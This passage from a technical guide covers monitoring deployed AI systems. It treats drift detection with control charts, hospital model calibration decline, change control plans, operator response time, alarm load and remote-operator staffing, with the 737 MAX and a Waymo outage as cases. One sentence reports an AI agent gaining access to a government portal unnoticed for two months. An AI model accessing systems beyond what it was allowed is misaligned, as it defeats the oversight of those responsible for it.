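where xₜ is this month's count, μ₀ is the normal average and k is an allowance for chance variation. The chart signals when S passes a threshold. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four for the threshold. To detect a doubling from four errors to eight, it is better to set k = 2, halfway between the two. The chart then adds each month's errors, subtracts 6 and never goes below zero. Let it signal when S reaches 5.

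If the auditors find 4, 7, 9 and 8 errors in four successive months, the cumulative-sum statistic S is 0, 1, 4 and 6. The cumulative-sum chart signals in the fourth month, but the monthly chart does not signal in any of the four.

The table gives the averages that follow from the binomial distribution.

| Audits a month and rule | Time between false alarms | Time to signal a rise to 3% | Time to signal a rise to 4% |
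|---|---|---|---|
| 200, ten errors in a month | 11 years | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 200, cumulative sum of 5 | 16 years | 9.5 months | 3.1 months |
| 400, 17 errors in a month | 25 years | 10 months | 2.3 months |
| 800, 28 errors in a month | 22 years | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |

The cumulative sum needs no extra samples and does slightly better than the monthly chart in every column. It helps about as much as doubling the sample for the smaller rise, to 3%, but less for the larger rise. Lowering its threshold from 5 to 4 shortens the time to detect a doubling of the rate to 2.6 months, but causes a false alarm about every 7 years instead of every 16.

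Performance on real data can be much worse than these averages, which assume that errors are independent and that auditors find them all. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes a test of cumulative-sum charts in 48 runs, each with an artificial shift halfway through. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the charts detected 41 of the shifts but also produced 59 false alarms, about one for every ten periods without a shift. Raising the threshold to eight standard deviations reduced the false alarms to 11, but the charts detected only 38 shifts, and the average delay in detecting those 38 rose from 1.5 periods to 2.9. An owner should therefore test a threshold on past data before relying on it.

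The reference rate also has to stay fixed. An error rate that grows by 6% a month doubles in a year, but a chart that compares each month with the one before would probably never signal, because the expected count rises only from 4 to 4.24 in the first month.

### Four hospital AIs over two years

Kopanitsa's study is useful because one large healthcare organisation ran four AI systems for 18 to 24 months without changing their models, inputs or alarm thresholds. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

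Kopanitsa measured the AI's AUROC and calibration slope. The AUROC is the chance that the AI assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the event than to one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope, which should be 1, shows whether differences between the AI's risk estimates match differences in what happens. At a slope of 0.69, if the AI gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ by a factor of only about five (10^0.69 = 4.9). The table shows each value before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards.

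| AI | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the AUROC hardly changed for six months while the calibration was already getting worse. The AI still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its risk figures no longer meant the same thing. This matters because staff respond when the risk passes a fixed threshold. Someone who tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The fourth system fits this pattern less well because its AUROC fell from the start, and by more than any other system's.

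In all four systems, the decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics, which had little to do with it. In the first two, the gaps were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not arrived yet, and unfinished notes. The hospital can count such gaps immediately, while the outcomes in these two systems take between one day and two weeks to arrive. These are correlations in one organisation's data, so they don't prove that filling the gaps would have kept the AIs accurate, but counting missing inputs takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

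Not every AI declines like this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 AI with an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74 with no lasting fall reported. It also cites a survey where only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic team, which had released 17 radiology algorithms into clinical use since 2019, had only recently increased its focus on monitoring them.

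### What the reviews found about practice

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues covers academic papers and "grey" literature, such as company documentation and preprints, but excludes language models. The team searched six databases and got 9,147 hits. Removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts left 322 candidates, and they found another 109 by following citations. After closer reading, they kept 136 studies, 100 academic and 36 grey.

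Nearly half of the 136 studies describe monitoring that does not require knowing the correct answers, and about half support logging. The evidence that the methods work is limited. About 53% of the studies tested their proposal in a laboratory, a simulation or a similar setting, and 24% offered a proposal without a real evaluation. Only 18 studies (13%) ran an evaluation in industry or with practitioners.

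A second review by some of the same researchers, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI in real use and includes language models. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 have no formal evaluation, mostly because the source is a supplier's website, 24 have an offline or controlled test, and nine have an evaluation in live operation. An owner who buys a monitoring tool should therefore test it on the plant's own past data, including periods with known problems.

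The 2026 review also found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. Sources most often reported difficulty, in 31 cases, with working out whether a problem came from the data, the model or the surrounding software. Only two sources monitored concept drift, which is a serious gap for a plant because heavier oil can make the AI wrong while every input looks normal.

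### From a signal to a decision

A signal means that errors have become more frequent than chance easily explains. The owner has to decide what the AI may do until the cause is found. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends giving somebody ownership of monitoring and agreeing on "stop rules" beforehand. On the separator, such a rule could limit the AI to inflows below 30 m³/h after a signal and leave the valve to the fallback controller above that. Agreeing on the rule in advance spares the shift supervisor an argument about lost production.

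The decisions then depend on what the investigation finds:

1. Investigate. Engineers compare the sensors with independent ones, rerun the recorded inputs and look at when the errors began. If a sensor has decayed, they replace it and leave the AI alone.
2. Restrict the operating domain. If the errors occur only at high inflow, the temporary limit can become permanent. This is often the quickest safe answer, but the fallback controller has to cope with the conditions that the AI gives up.
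3. Roll back. If the errors began with a new model version, the owner returns to the old one. This requires a stored copy of the old model together with its settings and input scaling. It does nothing about heavier oil.
4. Retrain. If the relation between inputs and right answers has changed, the AI needs new examples. Engineers have to remove data from faulty sensors first, or the AI learns the fault. They also need to mark the periods in which an operator or the fallback had control.
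5. Re-approve. The new version has to pass the tests again, both on old cases and on the conditions that caused the trouble. It can also run alongside the current version for a while without controlling anything. That reveals strange commands, but not how the liquid level would have responded to them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* gives a similar list for hospitals and adds two options, recalibrating the AI and withdrawing it. Recalibrating corrects the AI's risk figures without retraining the whole model. This could suit the sepsis system above, which kept most of its ability to rank patients by risk.

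After re-approval, the control chart restarts with the error rate from the approval tests as its baseline. An average of the preceding months would include the period of poor performance, so the chart would not flag the same decline if it happened again.

### Changes approved in advance

If every retrained version needs a full new approval, an owner may knowingly keep using a model that has got worse. FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. These let a manufacturer make changes that FDA authorised as part of the device's original application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

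Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain:

- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer can then introduce a change covered by the plan without a new application. A change outside the plan may still need one, and the FDA's guidance sets out when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Knobbe Martens, another law firm, points out that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

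A hypothetical plan for a sepsis AI could allow yearly retraining on recent patients, as long as the inputs and purpose stay the same. It could require each retrained version to have an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 on patients not used in training. A version with a slope of 0.85 would fail. Extending the AI from adults to children would be outside the plan.

The same approach would work for the separator, although FDA does not regulate it. The owner and whoever approves the AI could agree that retraining on data from a new well needs only a fixed set of tests, while a higher inflow limit needs a new safety assessment. The main benefit is that they choose the pass mark before anyone has a retrained model to defend.

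## Calculating whether the operator has time to act

A control chart can take months to show that an AI has got worse, but if the AI shuts the separator's outlet valve, the operator has only minutes to act. An alarm protects the vessel only if that is long enough for the operator to respond and the equipment to react. Before the plant starts up, engineers can estimate whether there is enough time.

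### Dividing up the process safety time

Process safety time is the time from a failure to the harmful event if no protective action is taken. Within it, an instrument or monitor has to detect the problem, and the alarm has to sound. The operator then goes through the steps described earlier: noticing, diagnosis, decision and action. Finally, the valve has to move and the level has to stop rising. The operator response time runs from noticing to action, and the time available for it is

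process safety time − time until the alarm − equipment response time.

Engineers do not all start the clock at the same moment. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the process-industry standard IEC 61511, which counts from the failure. Their own formula counts from the alarm:

process safety time = (value at the harmful event − value at the alarm) / rate of change.

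*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a note on automatic trips, counts time from the trip point because it may be impossible to tell when the failure began. Any of these starting points works as long as nobody subtracts the same delay twice.

### The separator's two failures

Suppose the separator has a high-level alarm at 60%. In the 20-minute failure, the level rises from 50% by an average of 2.5 points a minute, so the alarm sounds after 4 minutes. The operator closes a motor-driven inlet valve, because the outlet valve may be the part that has failed. The motor-driven valve is slower than the trip's own inlet valve, and some liquid is still in the pipe behind it, so the level keeps rising for 3 minutes after the operator starts closing it. The operator therefore has 20 − 4 − 3 = 13 minutes to act.

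With Akintoye and Harrow's formula, the process safety time is (100 − 60) / 2.5 = 16 minutes. Subtracting only the 3 minutes for the equipment again gives 13 minutes. An engineer who also subtracted the 4 minutes before the alarm would get 9 minutes.

The 13 minutes are enough to prevent overfilling, but may not be enough to prevent a shutdown. The level reaches the 85% trip limit after 14 minutes, so an operator who wants to avoid the trip has only 7 minutes.

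In the 6-minute failure, the same 4 and 3 minutes would total 7, more than the time available. The level alarm sounds sooner in a fast failure, after 1.2 minutes, but this leaves the operator only 1.8 minutes. An operator who happens to be watching the level might act in time, but the owner cannot rely on that, so the action has to be automatic.

The level may not rise at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check their results with a dynamic simulation of the plant. Suppose the separator's outlet closes gradually, so that the rate of rise grows steadily from zero. The vessel still overfills after 20 minutes, but the level takes 8.9 minutes to reach 60%, and the operator has about 8 minutes instead of 13. An alarm that compares inflow with outflow could sound earlier. The calculations below assume the alarm sounds after 4 minutes.

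HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks owners to set alarm levels so that operators can complete the defined response before the situation escalates. Lowering the separator's alarm to 55% would give the operator 2 more minutes, but ordinary fluctuations would set it off more often.

### Delays that the AI adds

A simple alarm compares a reading with a limit. An AI monitor's alarm can come later because a persistence filter waits for several bad readings, and the designer may let the fallback controller try to solve the problem before alerting the operator.

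The separator's monitor reacts when the level reaches 70% and needs up to 30 seconds to confirm the reading. If the fallback works, it stops the rise within 80 seconds of the level reaching 70%. The table shows how much time the operator gets with each of three alarms.

| What sets off the alarm | Time left in the 20-minute failure | Time left in the 6-minute failure |
|---|---|---|
| The level reaches 60% | 13 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
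| The monitor rejects the AI at 70% | 8.5 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
| The fallback has failed to stop the rise | 7.7 minutes | None |

The owner should therefore keep the simple level alarm even if the AI has a good monitor. If the AI's own command is at fault, an alarm for breaking the rule against closing the outlet during high inflow can sound almost at once, which leaves the operator nearly 17 minutes to act in the slow failure.

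Diagnosis can also take longer with an AI. Operators know that a conventional level controller opens the outlet when the level rises. An AI may have closed the outlet for a good reason, because of a false reading, or by mistake. If the operator spends 2 minutes finding out which, 11 of the 13 minutes remain. A procedure of closing the inlet first and investigating afterwards avoids most of this delay.

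For software agents, detection can take up most of the time. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it only in August, according to dates reported by SBS News and The Straits Times.

### Adding a safety margin

A common rule of thumb is that automatic trips should respond within half of the process safety time. Dearden calls this rule "somewhat arbitrary" and says the margin allows for equipment that slows down with age, for example because a valve starts to stick. The rule leaves room for the response time to double, which over ten years means growth of about 7% a year. Dearden finds that rate disconcertingly high and suggests 2% a year for valves in clean service, or a factor of 1.22 over ten years.

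In the separator's fast failure, the level takes 108 seconds to go from 85% to overfilling, so the half-time rule requires the trip to respond within 54 seconds. But if the trip's response time grows 2% a year, a new trip could take up to 88 seconds and still be fast enough ten years later, ignoring any error in the trip setting.

A margin for the operator has to cover differences between people and from one day to the next. In the slow failure, if the owner allows only half of the 20 minutes for the whole response, the operator has 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 minutes instead of 13, so whether a person can protect the separator depends on the margin. In the fast failure, half the time is 3 minutes, but the alarm and the inlet valve alone take 4.2, and no reasonable margin leaves the operator any time.

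### The 10-, 20- and 30-minute rules

Many owners compare the operator's time with a fixed minimum. These minimum times come from different places:

- **10 minutes.** The functional-safety consultancy exida describes a company that does not count an alarm as protection if the process safety time is under 10 minutes, in exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009). The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a blog article, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for action from the control room, and says that action out in the plant could need considerably longer.
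- **20 minutes.** exida's own criteria give the operator more than 20 minutes to perform the shutdown. Akintoye and Harrow cite a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes from EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems.
- **30 minutes.** Nuclear designers commonly assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then.

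Owners should check whether a minimum applies to the operator's own time or to the whole process safety time. The company in exida's example applies its 10-minute minimum to the whole process safety time. If the alarm took 4 of those minutes and the valve 3, the operator would have only 3. The separator's 13 minutes meet a 10-minute minimum for the operator's own time only if the margin is no more than 3 minutes, and they do not meet the stricter rules.

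These rules can exclude operators from a large part of a plant's protection. Akintoye and Harrow applied the 20-to-30-minute minimum to a distillation column in a chemical plant. In one simulation, they closed the refrigerant valve of a condenser and timed how long the gas leaving a compressor took to heat from the 80°C alarm to the 120°C limit. They also simulated a blocked outlet at the top of the column, which raises the pressure, and a loss of liquid at the bottom. The time was well below the minimum in all three cases, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as a layer of protection. Such an alarm may still help the operator, but an automatic system has to provide the protection.

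### How much credit an operator gets

The "credit" for an operator is the reduction in risk that a safety calculation may claim for the operator's response. HSE typically allows a factor of 10, and at most 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (OG47) explains what an owner must provide to claim any credit in a major-accident scenario. The alarm function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve or other device the operator uses to act.

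OG47 classifies an alarm function by how much the owner claims it reduces the risk. A function claimed to reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10 counts as low-integrity, though it still needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If the owner claims a factor of more than 10, the alarm and the operator become part of a safety instrumented system and must meet the same standard as an automatic trip. HSE deliberately gives no figure in OG47 for the operator's reliability, because it considers the methods for estimating it to be a matter for experts and prone to user error.

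For safety-related alarms, HSE lists these conditions from EEMUA 191:

- The alarm is independent of the process control system, unless that system is itself safety-related.
- Each alarm has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the operator has trained for it.
- The alarm has the highest priority, looks different from other alarms and stays on view while it is active.
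- The owner states the operator's workload and performance, and verifies them.

To accept a 0.1 probability of failure, exida also requires clear signs that a shutdown is necessary and an operator who is always monitoring the process, with someone to take over during breaks. If any condition is unmet, including the 20 minutes, exida gives no credit. It accepts 0.01 only where operators have practised the response until it is automatic, which it says plants rarely achieve.

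The operator's 0.1 probability of failure doesn't include equipment failures. If the separator's alarm sensor and inlet valve each fail 1 time in 100, the whole function works with a probability of 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.882. It fails in about 12% of demands and reduces the risk by a factor of about 8.5, not 10.

The credit also applies only to failures that are slow enough. In the earlier calculation for the AI with a monitor, fallback and trip, the vessel overfills about once in 1,000 years without any help from the operator. If the owner accepts a 10-minute minimum and three quarters of the failures are slow, the average probability that the operator's function fails is

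0.75 × 0.118 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.34.

The vessel then overfills about once in 3,000 years. Applying the credit to every failure would give about once in 8,500 years, which is almost three times too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the motor-driven valve still work when something such as a power failure defeats the trip.

Operators faced a rush of alarms during the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE then recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

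### Measured response times

Neither exida nor Akintoye and Harrow back up their minimum times with measured response times. Researchers have measured response times much more thoroughly for drivers taking over from automated driving. Those times are in seconds and don't apply to a control room, but they show how widely people differ and what slows them down.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It counted takeover time from the request to take over, or from the critical event, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 averages for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Most were near the low end of the range, with a long tail of slower ones. The slowest average came from an experiment that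 gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have reacted.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

- Holding a device, such as a phone, added 1.33 seconds on average.
- Having more time available added 1.35 seconds, because drivers who are not in a hurry look around before they act.
- Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over.
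- A sound was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual request, though this result rests on few studies.

The real spread is probably larger. Some studies left out drivers who never reacted, which makes the averages too low. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers may well have been trained test drivers who were expecting trouble, so this is weak evidence that ordinary drivers react faster on the road than in simulators.

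Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer, because a driver who has started to steer still needs time to avoid the obstacle. In studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different traffic situations and different measures of success. Drivers can mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, so more time is not always better. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adjusting the budget to it, but the prediction has to be available before the request, and the right buffer is still uncertain.

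### Why the average is the wrong design value

A person who responds after the harmful event has failed, no matter how quickly others respond. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about collisions, which depend on outliers rather than the average.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the slow end. In 14 studies that reported both values, the average was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common curve with a long tail of slow responses, an average of 2.72 seconds implies that:

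- half of the drivers need more than 2.4 seconds
- 40% need more than the average
- 5% need more than 5.3 seconds
- 1% need more than 7.4 seconds
- 0.1% need more than 10.7 seconds.

A time budget equal to the average would therefore be too short for 40% of drivers. With the 7-second budget common in experiments, about 1 driver in 70 would not even begin steering or braking in time. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set safe budgets, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

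The same calculation works for the separator. Suppose simulator exercises give a median operator response time of 6 minutes, and 1 response in 20 takes more than 16 minutes. If response times follow a log-normal distribution, about 10% of responses take longer than the 13 minutes available, even though the average is only about 7 minutes. Late responses alone then use up the whole 0.1 allowance, before the owner counts operators who act in time but do the wrong thing.

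Delays caused by the AI make this worse. If every operator needs 2 more minutes to understand what the AI was doing, about 16% respond too late. Even without those 2 minutes, 28% respond too late if the alarm comes only when the monitor rejects the AI at 70%. Late responses would fall to 1% only if the operator had 24 minutes, which is longer than the entire process safety time.

The owner should therefore choose the acceptable share of late responses first, then compare the time available with the response time that only that share of responses exceeds. To support a share below 10%, the earlier formula for error-free samples requires 29 exercises in a row without a late response, preferably with different operators. Only unannounced first attempts should count, because people respond faster when they expect an alarm or have just practised. An operator who does not respond counts as late.

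### The pilot response assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a safety assessment assumes a quick response without testing it under realistic conditions. A conventional automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted when either of two sensors showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, examines how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it should not.

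Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to counter it. The assumption did not specify a response time in seconds, and guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed it. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but did so by moving the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore saw the nose drop and felt the control forces, but did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor causes.

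In flight, those warnings came together. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. NTSB compares three flights with a faulty sensor:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric stabilizer control. He switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The aircraft landed safely.
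- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered MCAS again and again. It moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in the last 6 minutes or so. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the captain began to counter the first movement about 3 seconds after it ended. The crew apparently switched off the electric control after the second, but the nose remained hard to hold up. Shortly before the crash, the flight data suggest that the control was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

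None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for all the warnings a failure can cause, and that the FAA develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses.

The Ethiopian captain's first reaction was fast by the standards of the driving studies, but it did not end the danger, because MCAS could act again 5 seconds after a pilot's correction. A time budget should therefore run until the equipment is safe and stays safe. If the separator's operator opens the outlet valve by hand and the AI can close it again, the response is incomplete. Exercises that measure response time should also reproduce the original fault, such as a stuck level sensor, with every alarm and false reading it causes.

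## Setting alarm load and staffing for normal and critical conditions

In the slow failure, the separator's operator has 13 minutes to respond, but only if nothing else needs attention. Suppose 20 other alarms arrive in the ten minutes before the level alarm, and the operator needs a minute for each. Ten are still unhandled when the level alarm sounds, and working through them in order takes 10 of the 13 minutes. The owner therefore has to plan how many alarms an operator receives, both on ordinary days and during upsets, and how many operators share them.

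### How many alarms an operator can handle

HSE wants every alarm to signal a condition that needs timely assessment or action, and to have a defined response. If the separator's fallback controller takes over for a minute and the operator has nothing to do, the event belongs in the log or on a display. An alarm is warranted if the fallback fails to stop the rise.

The usual limits come from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 (the American standard) and IEC 62682 (its international counterpart). The table follows *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre.

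| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in steady operation | About 1 in ten minutes (144 a day) | More than 2 in ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The 1% target for time spent in flood still allows about seven hours of floods a month. The guide also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At 144 alarms a day, about seven would be high-priority, few enough for each to stand out.

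The limit for steady operation rests mostly on consensus. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator is expected to take ten minutes on average to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. More evidence supports the flood limit. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a video analysis of operators handling upsets in a simulator, who took about 49 seconds per alarm on average. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

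The limit of 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, and one difficult alarm can easily take the whole ten minutes. The companies in Reising and Montgomery's study objected that the limits aren't adjusted for a plant's size, complexity or automation. The IChemE Safety Centre says the limits apply to process plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to calibrate them. A hospital ward or a vehicle fleet therefore shouldn't adopt 144 alarms a day without calibration.

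### What plants have measured

Many plants have been far above the limits. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives these industry averages:

| Industry | Alarms a day | Peak in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other | 900 | 180 |

The averages come from Matrikon, a supplier of alarm-management software, and are not entirely consistent. Matrikon gives the power industry's average as 2,000 alarms a day, which is about 14 every ten minutes, but also as 8 every ten minutes. It gives the same split of priorities for all four industries, with 35% of alarms high-priority. In oil and gas, that would be 420 high-priority alarms a day instead of seven.

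Reising and Montgomery's figures are lower. They collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, and found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one. Including upsets raised the average, but companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, which lowered it.

Hardly any console met the limit for upsets. Two never had more than 20 alarms in any ten-minute period, possibly because nothing serious went wrong there during the study. Twenty-four of the 37 had more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. These figures are at least 15 years old, so they are weak evidence about control rooms today. An owner should count the alarms in the plant's own log before adding any from an AI.

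### The false alarms of ten monitors

Suppose a monitor checks the separator's AI once a minute and wrongly rejects 1% of correct results. If every rejection raises an alarm, the monitor produces

24 × 60 × 0.01 = 14.4 false alarms a day.

Ten such monitors would produce 144 false alarms a day, which is the whole recommended load before counting the plant's other alarms. The 1% rate is also optimistic compared with the earlier runway tests, where the monitor that reduced availability least wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. At that rate, a single monitor would raise 95 false alarms a day.

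If a real fault occurs once a week and the monitor detects it 90% of the time, one monitor raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and 100.8 false ones a week. Just under 0.9% of its alarms (0.9 / 101.7) are real. Operators who check more than a hundred false alarms for each real one have good reason to check later alarms less carefully.

False alarms average 144 a day whether or not the false rejections are independent of each other, but their timing differs. If rejections are independent across minutes and monitors, the operator gets about one false alarm every ten minutes, and practically never more than ten in ten minutes. If all ten monitors share a level sensor, and a noisy reading makes them reject together for ten minutes at a time, the operator gets 100 alarms in ten minutes about 1.4 times a day.

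The table shows how many false alarms remain per day after grouping and after a persistence filter. Grouping raises one alarm for all monitors that reject a result in the same minute. The persistence filter raises one alarm when a monitor rejects two results in a row, then no more until that monitor accepts a result.

| Alarm rule | Independent rejections | Shared ten-minute episodes |
|---|---|---|
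| Every rejection | 144 | 144 |
| Grouping | 138 | 14 |
| Persistence filter | 1.4 | 14 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Grouping hardly reduces the alarms caused by independent errors, because these errors seldom coincide. The persistence filter is very effective against them. It raises the share of one monitor's alarms that are real to nearly half, if the monitor still detects 90% of faults. If the false rejections come in ten-minute episodes, the share is only about 8%.

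Both measures have drawbacks. The filter adds a minute's delay here, which is acceptable in the 20-minute failure but not in the 6-minute one. A group alarm can hide a second fault that begins while the first is active, so the operator needs a way to see which monitors in the group are in alarm.

Prioritising alarms lets the operator deal with the separator's level alarm before the ten already waiting, although it does not reduce the number of alarms. It works only if the owner gives most monitor rejections low priority. This may be hard to agree on, because the team responsible for each monitor is likely to consider its own alarms important.

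The alarms that sound most often are usually the sensible place to start. In a petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by only 26%, from about one alarm a minute, and remained far above the target.

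### Milford Haven, 1994

Operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, according to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000). That is 25 alarms a minute, so keeping up would have taken 25 operators if each alarm took about a minute to handle.

Besides the alarm problems, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A clear display of the valve's true position might have helped more than any number of alarms.

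An acceptable alarm rate on ordinary days does not protect operators from an alarm flood during an incident. Before the fatal 1998 explosions at an Australian gas plant, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, according to the Energy Institute. That is two to three times the recommended number, but well below the industry averages above. During one incident they received 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute. The Energy Institute says operators who receive even 10 alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem by other means.

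### Why average workload is the wrong basis for staffing

The same problem arises when a few people supervise many AI systems, such as driverless vehicles that request help from a remote operator. Let 100 systems each make one request an hour, and let each request take an operator two minutes. The average number of busy operators is

100 × 1 × 2 / 60 = 3.3.

Three operators are too few because they can handle only 90 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 10 every hour. Four can keep up on average, but requests arrive irregularly, sometimes five within a minute, so some have to wait. The table calculates these waits with the standard queueing formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary around two minutes. The last column instead assumes that all 100 systems make a request at once and that each request takes exactly two minutes.

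| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds | About 33 minutes |
| 10 | Under 1% | Under 1 second | 20 minutes |
| 20 | Practically none | Practically none | 10 minutes |

With six operators, the service seems amply staffed on an ordinary day. Operators are busy a little over half the time, and the average wait is seven seconds. The owner could not tell from months of such records that simultaneous requests from every system would take 33 minutes to clear. If new requests kept arriving at the usual rate, clearing the backlog would take about 75 minutes, because the new requests would occupy 3.3 of the six operators.

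Simultaneous requests are likely whenever the systems share something that can fail or change, such as a power supply, a radio network, the weather or a software version. The first three columns assume that requests are independent, so they don't hold in these cases. The requests can also depend on each other. Photographs of the power cut described below show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. An operator who answers the longest-waiting car first can't get it moving if another car is standing in front of it.

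### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also request confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it was safe to proceed, and would then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, when the fleet was smaller.

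Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours afterward. From about 5 pm, requests were well above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

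Some cars stopped more than once, so several accounts are wrong to report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. According to the filing, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the cars, about 60 in total.

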